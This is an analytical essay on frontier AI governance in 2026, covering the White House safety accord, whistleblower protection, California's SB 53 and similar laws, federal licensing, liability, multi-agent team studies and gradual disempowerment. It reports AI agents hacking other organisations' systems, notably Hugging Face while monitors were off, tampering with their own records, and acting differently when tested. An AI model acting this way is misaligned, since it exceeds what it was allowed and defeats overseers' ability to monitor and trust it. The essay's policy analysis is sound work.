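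The text is less than 400 words long. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as in use. They also have to ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
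- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law.

The part about hacking responds to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The second layer could have helped at OpenAI, because a team responsible for checking the controls might have noticed that the hacking tests were running without monitors.

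The fourth layer depends on how much power the board has. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Directors who remember this may hesitate to insist on an unpopular safety measure.

The accord contains no capability thresholds and never requires a company to stop or anyone to publish an audit. Trump called it "morally binding", but there are no penalties for breaking it. Basu reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

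The accord also doesn't define an independent auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that a firm could audit controls it had helped to design, or agree to leave the main risks out of its assessment, and the developer would still have kept its promise. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the accord does leave this gap. For example, METR and Accenture have very different commercial interests in AI, yet either would seem to qualify.

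The government has since added some pressure. In early October, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. According to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026), the task force took its first action because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders then warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate late reports of incidents or inadequate fixes. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, ending in mid-February 2027. Attendees didn't discuss new laws or rules, but one of the task force's vice chairs is building a system for companies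 to report breaches and other problems.

On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
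| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

The deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for setting the standards that the auditors will presumably check. The audits have no completion deadline, so the board committees may hold their first reviews without any outside findings. Still, outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, which makes these promises easier to check than most of the 2023 promises.

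### Staff who object

Employees often know about a broken promise long before outsiders do. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. Fortune reported the following year that the team never got it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

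OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused even though the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it wouldn't take anyone's shares.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such agreements, let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not punish people who went public after other channels failed. According to the letter, ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts. Breaking a voluntary promise often isn't illegal, so someone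 who reports it may have no protection. Some states have begun to fill this gap for AI.

Evidence from other industries suggests that protecting whistleblowers is worthwhile. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the financial regulator. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. But most of the whistleblowers whose names became known said they had lost their jobs or had their duties changed. An AI safety problem may also be harder to prove than a false invoice, because colleagues can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is.

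Staff don't always push for caution. Many own shares in their employer, and the 700 who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023 helped overturn a decision by the board that was supposed to protect the company's mission. But the 2026 letter on pacing shows that many people in the industry support preparing for a slowdown, though some signed it anonymously.

A good written policy also doesn't guarantee that staff who raise concerns will be treated well. The July 2025 AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI later dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms. The public doesn't know enough to say whether this was retaliation, but colleagues deciding whether to report a problem will have noticed it. The White House accord doesn't mention protection for staff, although its second layer depends on employees being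 willing to tell their managers when a control has failed.

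## What law adds to technical safety, and where it falls short

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires these companies to write, publish and follow a framework, but they choose what goes in it. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), they can also change it, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore left Anthropic free in February to drop its commitment to pause.

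SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but its new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An OpenAI engineer without those duties who noticed the agents' message board would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Legal tools and the knowledge they require

Disclosure duties require the least technical knowledge from regulators, who can make a company publish its safety tests without knowing which tests are best. But someone has to define which events the company must report, and if the definition is too narrow, officials may take a lack of reports as a sign that nothing has gone wrong.

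Mandatory testing works only if the test measures the danger and the model behaves the same way when it recognises that it is being tested. Lawmakers can require tests without setting a pass mark, but then the results only inform people.

Licensing, which forbids a company from training or releasing a model without permission, needs a pass mark too. Drug regulators can set one because clinical trials measure how many patients recover. An AI regulator would have to judge safety cases, and Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one. Regulators may also need to forecast what models will be able to do. The California Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot initiative that would let a commission delay some "capability expansions", so the commission's staff would have to recognise a dangerous expansion before it happened.

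Liability postpones the technical questions until after the harm, when there is more evidence, but a court must still decide what caused the loss and what a careful developer would have done. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which is much older than frontier AI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Office of the Attorney General, 2026) alleges that the company knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and wants civil penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of other agents but left those monitors off in this test, which may help the state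 show what reasonable care looks like.

Emergency powers let officials order a shutdown, but they depend on a shutdown procedure that works and on somebody noticing the danger in time. OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so no official could have ordered the company to stop it.

### Who must show what, and to whom

Three US states have now passed frontier AI laws. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach to general-purpose models.

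| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must show, and to whom | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year | A published framework and a report on each new model; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
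| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | A published framework; registration with the state | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
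| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Model tests, risk reduction, cybersecurity and documentation, overseen by the European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European penalties are much larger. For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $900 million, or 900 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. It can also examine a model directly and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. A voluntary code of practice adds some details, including deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents. Providers of less capable general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing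 a summary of its training data.

Illinois goes furthest on checking compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the state's audit requirement the first in the country. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors may see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid according to their findings. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the audit checks whether the company has met its legal duties, including following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The engrossed version also delays the framework requirement until 2028.

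The revenue test leaves a gap in all three states. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train a highly capable model and avoid most of the duties. In California it would still have to report critical incidents, but SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. The number of models covered will still grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

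### What SB 53 has achieved

SB 53 came out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a policy of "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that under this policy, developers design their own precautions and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies check their claims. This should give lawmakers better information for writing later rules.

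SB 53's clearest achievement so far is that other states have copied it. It is too early to tell how much useful evidence the law will produce, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step, but says California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. Several of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.

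Other critics doubt that the state can verify compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to check and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

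### Federal licensing without a statute

The federal government has no comparable law, but in 2026 it intervened more forcefully than any state. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, then design a voluntary process for assessing unreleased models. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

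Ten days later, the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). The Commerce Department did this through export controls. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed under government pressure to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted users at first. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company saying this shouldn't become "the long-term default".

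The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the federal framework is voluntary in name only. This is persuasive because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products overnight has good reason to ask permission first. But a licensing statute would normally set out the standard and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August and didn't publish it.

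Keeping a benchmark secret prevents developers from training models to pass it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether it measures the right thing. A test of hacking skills, for example, could miss a misaligned model whose hacking skills are modest. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* criticises the reliance on executive discretion instead of ordinary rules. The James Madison Institute, which opposes vetting models before release, warns that an administration could use its power over a company's revenue to extract concessions, including limits on speech.

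Congress could replace this discretion with a statute, but its members disagree about what the statute should do. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Another, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products so that people injured by them could sue more easily.

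Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. They also objected that it would override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Requiring a court's approval would limit the abuses that the James Madison Institute fears. But to block a model, a judge would have to conclude that a catastrophe was imminent from tests that can't reliably show how the model behaves when unobserved. Amodei's November principles would give the government broader powers.

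### Danger before release

Many legal duties begin when a company releases a model. SB 53 requires a report on each new model at that point, and Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Such duties can come too late for harm that begins in an internal test, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

SB 53 does cover some internal risks, through the summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. But Mission Local reports that an official from that office told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. The law's four kinds of critical incident are:

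- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The last kind doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's wording is narrower than that. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff, and some of the agents tampered with their records. California could arguably have demanded a report if it considered the tampering evidence of a greater catastrophic risk.

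In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. According to Lawfare, it would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harms. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That should include the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the message board that staff noticed in May, which had harmed no outsider.

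In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) go further and propose that policymakers oversee the creation of scientifically based rules for AI research. They concede that a sufficiently powerful misaligned model might escape from any test environment. But procedural rules require less knowledge than a licence, because an inspector who doesn't know whether the model was aligned can still check whether monitors were running and whether somebody had the authority to stop a test.

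California may try something similar. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends state safety standards, independent tests throughout training, development and deployment, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom has also signed laws that set up a system of independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors, but the November proposals for shutdowns and caps are only recommendations so far.

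### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to all these laws. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The Carnegie report describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which early rules may be ineffective and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm.

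California's SB 1047 shows both the value and the limits of law. Eight members of Congress from California opposed the bill in 2024, calling its concerns "hypothetical". The attack on Hugging Face came less than two years later. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have moved state policy forward by about two years. But Newsom objected at the time that focusing on the largest models could give people a false sense of security, which is a fair criticism of computing thresholds.

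One response is to pass laws that collect evidence first, as SB 53 does. Another is to make rules easier to revise. Early drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general update its definitions, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators removed this power. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. By contrast, the European Commission can change its computing threshold without a new law.

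Lawmakers can also write rules that expire unless renewed. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 as a temporary measure and has renewed it several times, most recently until the end of 2027. An expiry date forces lawmakers to look at a rule again. But AI companies may be richer and more influential by then, and if they dislike the rule, they only have to block its renewal. It may be better to make the duty to test permanent and let only the detailed testing requirements expire.

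### When nobody could pay the damages

Liability discourages carelessness only up to the amount a company can lose. Suppose a training run has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If the developer is worth $500 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. On average, it would save money by skipping a $1 billion precaution that removed the risk.

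The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $9.5 trillion more damage than a court could ever collect, and one catastrophe is likely for every 1,000 similar accidents. Each accident should then cost the developer an additional $9.5 billion. This would give companies a reason to take near misses seriously. But the penalty depends directly on the 1,000, an invented number that nobody can replace with a reliable one.

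Weil also supports compulsory insurance. A developer would then pay for risk before an accident, and its insurer would have a reason to inspect its precautions. But insurers have little history of AI claims, and in 2025 several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

Nuclear power suggests that insurance can cover only part of the cost of a major disaster. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, then contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. Together these provide about $16 billion, while the Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion. Insurance provides no incentive to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Law can reduce that risk only by preventing the accident through tests, licences or emergency powers.

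### The case against heavier regulation

The strongest objection is that laws can lock in bad standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. If a 2024 law had required a particular test for deception, models that had learned to recognise the test might now pass it. A requirement to monitor models' written reasoning could also become useless if models stopped writing down their plans, and companies would still have to pay for the monitoring.

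Compliance also costs large companies proportionately less. If it costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and less than 0.02% for one earning $30 billion. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting companies below a revenue threshold from most duties, but this also exempts well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell. It is therefore difficult to use a revenue threshold to protect small competitors and still cover every dangerous model.

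Another drawback of regulation is delay. RANE warns that federal restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that released models in Europe late or not at all. Regulation may be part of the reason, but the EU's AI Act can't explain the delays in Britain, which has no equivalent law.

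These objections apply most strongly to licences and detailed technical rules. They are much weaker against a broader duty to report incidents, which would not write a safety standard into law and would cost little compared with training a frontier model. The difficulty with such a duty is the number of incidents. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of them, and a state office that received them all would need engineers who could tell which ones mattered.

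## Would well-aligned AI still leave serious harm?

People could suffer serious harm even if every AI system did exactly what its user intended. Agents would pay the right invoices, and none would hack a company to pass a test. But well-behaved agents might behave worse in groups, governments and companies might stop needing people, or users might want something terrible. A state office that received a report on every misaligned agent could still miss these harms.

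Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) that alignment is ill-defined, that nobody can guarantee it, and that it wouldn't be enough anyway.

The first claim is partly about people's values, which conflict, change over time and may change because of AI. It is also about hindsight. Großmann imagines an AI system in 2000 that delights its makers by inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If transformers later led to a disaster, anyone who judged alignment by results would have to call the system misaligned. He therefore wants researchers to set the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time.

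The second claim rests on results like Rice's theorem and on the known failures of training, testing and monitoring. But Großmann accepts that narrow goals are achievable under restricted conditions, so "not solvable" in his title means "not guaranteed in every situation", and few safety measures offer that guarantee.

The third claim, which Großmann argues for, is that alignment does not "compose", meaning that a group of aligned agents isn't necessarily an aligned group, and an aligned group may still do harm when it interacts with markets and governments. This claim would matter most if the other two turned out to be wrong.

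### When agents work in groups

Many businesses now use several agents together, each with its own role. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running on the same model. Its main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic trained to follow its published principles.

In 10 of the 12 tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business plan. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

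The teams produced better business results, but their work was less ethical. A grading model scored the plans from 1 to 7 on principles adapted from Claude's constitution, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals got a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the plans also preferred the single agents' work, rating it 0.72 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams.

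Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the transcripts. Managers split the work into pieces, and an agent whose only task was to forecast revenue seldom asked whether the plan was fair. Agents with broader roles sometimes objected, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed.

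A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings.

| Setting | Single agents' ethics lead with Opus 4.1 (scale of 0 to 1) | With Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

So better training of the individual model can improve the team, but not reliably. A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and Matthews, 2026), found no clear trend in the gap as models became more capable. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another. Putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Having agents criticise each other's work or coordinate in a group chat did not. Srinivasan and Matthews attribute much of the gap to diffusion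 of responsibility, in which each agent leaves problems for the others to deal with.

These results support the claim that alignment doesn't carry over automatically from one agent to a team. They don't show that perfectly aligned agents would form a misaligned team because, as Großmann acknowledges, none of the agents was known to be perfectly aligned. Teamwork may have exposed a weakness the individual agents already had. Whether the teams count as misaligned also depends on whose intentions are the standard. They did more of what their clients asked for and less of what Anthropic wanted, so a client who cared only about profit might call the team better aligned.

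In a different kind of experiment, agents talked each other out of their own opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 copies of a model in a group and gave them two opposing opinions, A and B. At each step, one agent saw what all the others thought and chose a side. The researchers repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and found that one formula fitted nearly all the results:

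P(agent chooses A) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If 95% of the group supports B, an agent chooses A only 4% of the time, so the group stays with B even though every member leans towards A. If h were 0.5, an agent in that same group would choose A 17% of the time, which is enough for the group to drift back towards A.

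About 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group of Google's Gemini agents in this way, and about 30% could trap ChatGPT agents. Outsiders could also push a group into the trap. In one case, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, then removed them, and the group kept its new opinion. They describe the number needed as small, but 35 is a lot compared with 50. They also count an agent as aligned if it holds its model's default opinion, whether or not that opinion is a good one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that groups are hard to predict than that they are dangerous.

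Discussion between models can also shift their moral judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), six models responded to dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others. All six rated the harm as more acceptable after discussing it in groups of two or three than when they reasoned alone.

In a clearer case of harm from interaction, no agent misbehaves. Großmann points out that many institutions rely on the effort it takes to file a complaint or an application. Suppose a planning office gets 50 objections a week, each of which takes two hours to write and ten minutes to read. An official can read them all in about eight hours. If AI cuts the writing time to two minutes and people spend as long as before on objections, the office will get 3,000 a week, which would take 500 hours to read. The office could then no longer do its job, even though every assistant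 did what its user wanted.

### The slow loss of human influence

The planning office could hire its own AI to read the objections. It might then hire another to decide on them, and eventually the residents and officials would have little to do with planning. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including Krueger and the computer scientist David Duvenaud, argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something similar could happen to a whole civilisation, without any AI seizing power:

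1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. People do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars, and they can refuse.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better way to do each of these things, so replacing people makes sense in each case.
3. Organisations that keep relying on people lose out to those that don't.
4. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies then loses little by ignoring its citizens. The companies can also use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.
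5. People end up with hardly any say over their future, although every AI did as its operator asked.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". For example, if workers produce 90% of a country's output, a general strike stops nearly everything and the government has to negotiate. If they produce only 2%, the government can wait out the strike.

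The first step is plausible but incomplete. States also look after pensioners and disabled people who can't work, though they can vote and have relatives who do work. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial test, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions may therefore outlast the conditions that helped create them, at least for some decades.

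The standard objection from economists to the second step is that even if AI is better at everything, people should still find work in whatever they are least bad at, because trade benefits both sides. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but replies that wages aren't the only burden of employing people. Companies don't hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour, for example, partly because it's illegal and partly because it's more trouble than it's worth.

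People might not need jobs if they own the AI, since the profits would go to them. Duvenaud favours arrangements that would secure this, but considers them fragile. His example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. People with no savings when their labour lost its value would have nothing to invest. Even a rising income might not be enough. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of income fell from 100% to 5%, they would have five times as much money as before. But if land prices rose with the economy, they could afford only a twentieth as much land.

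The most important objection is that aligned AI would warn people about all this and help them prevent it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why it might not be enough. First, people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as many did before the First World War. Second, governments may not let citizens have AI that is fully on their side. Governments already have good reasons to stop AI from helping people make bombs, and could also stop it from helping them organise an effective protest.

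In the discussion of Mowshowitz's review, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors said the disagreement was about whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Suppose several states in an arms race each have a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a deal that human diplomats would have missed, but they might also find cleverer threats or advise their governments that any deal would weaken them later. Nobody has good evidence on this yet. The experiments on teams are a mild warning, because adding capable agents didn't make the groups better at noticing shared problems.

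Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than the paper. He argues that if people can't coordinate to pause AI development, they are even less likely to coordinate to limit its use, because every firm and country gains by using it more. This may be too gloomy. A pause has to bind every leading developer, but one country acting alone can keep human judges or guarantee its citizens a share of AI profits. Such measures might put it at a small competitive disadvantage in some areas and a ruinous one in others, such as defence.

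*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism of gradual scenarios, that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That progress could well cause its own interruption, because people who lose their jobs will still have votes for a while and may use them to slow it down. This is the kind of correction the paper warns could stop working, so the outcome depends on whether voters react before they lose their influence.

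### Obedience to the wrong people

A government could use alignment methods to weaken its citizens' influence deliberately, rather than wait for it to decline gradually. "Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit" (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that every major alignment method also works for censorship. A developer can remove facts from the training data, train the model to refuse certain questions, or add a filter that deletes unwelcome answers, and these methods work the same way whether the subject is bomb-making or a massacre the government wants to hide.

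Most of their evidence comes from China. Since August 2023, its rules have required AI output to reflect "socialist core values". The internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, as well as 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse to answer. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists also watched a Chinese chatbot replace an answer critical of President Xi with a refusal.

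Censorship can spread to models whose developers never intended it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had influenced so much of the text available for training.

Companies can misuse these methods too. According to Ball and Hackemann, Elon Musk had the chatbot Grok changed to reflect his political views, apparently by editing the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. Some of the edits also led Grok to praise Hitler. Users can notice when crude methods backfire like this. A better method would have produced the intended slant without the obvious side effects, so progress in alignment makes this kind of misuse harder to detect.

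Governments can censor without alignment by banning foreign models, as China has done. But people know when a product is banned, while someone who gets a slightly slanted answer may never find out. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. They recommend tests outsiders can run without the developer's help to detect political bias and missing information. They also recommend enough competition that users can switch to another model, but this won't help people whose government permits only approved models.

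Obedient AI could also make it easier to seize power by force. Duvenaud points out that someone planning a coup today has to persuade many commanders and soldiers, any of whom may refuse. Replacing them with obedient robots would remove that safeguard. If a plot needs 100 officers, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it needs only one administrator who controls a robot army and has the same 5% chance of exposing it, the plot has a 95% chance of staying secret.

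Training robots to obey the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, might restore some of this protection. But someone must be able to update the robots' training, and whoever controls the updates could remove the restriction before a coup.

### Are these failures of alignment?

Großmann's third claim is interesting only if alignment means something narrow, such as doing what the user or developer intends. Alignment with society as a whole would presumably rule out a censor's chatbot and an economy that had no use for people, since most people don't want these harms. But if every serious harm counts as misalignment, then by definition aligned AI can't cause serious harm, and the claim is false. His first claim also supports a narrow definition, because researchers can't test for a property that depends on how everything turns out.

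If alignment is defined narrowly, the third claim looks right, almost by definition, about AI that obeys the wrong people. It is plausible but unproven about the gradual loss of influence. It is weakest on teams of agents, because better training or a safety lead could often reduce the faults found in those experiments. Those faults look like ordinary alignment problems that developers had not tested for.

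The choice of definition also affects who people expect to act. If gradual disempowerment is an alignment failure, people would naturally look to engineers, who would have to build AI that refused to replace workers or resisted a government's orders. One commenter on Mowshowitz's review imagined an AI that refused economically useful work if it let users replace people, and doubted that any company would want it. A company that did build such a system would be making decisions about work and government that voters normally make. If the problem is called political, people would look to legislatures, which can decide how to tax AI profits, who owns the companies and which decisions people must make themselves.

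Managing the risks from teams of agents is mainly a job for developers and the businesses that assemble them. They need to test each team as a whole, as well as each model in it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. Businesses also need to keep records of who deployed each agent. Großmann wants those people to remain identifiable and accountable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists agent IDs and reputation systems among its research priorities. An overwhelmed planning office could use such IDs to limit how many objections each person files.

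Preventing censorship and coups requires both technical and societal work. Engineers can design systems so that no single person can change an army's instructions unnoticed, but courts and legislatures have to require such designs and decide who may authorise a change. A ruler who already controls the courts and the developers won't introduce these protections, so they have to be in place before anyone gains that control.

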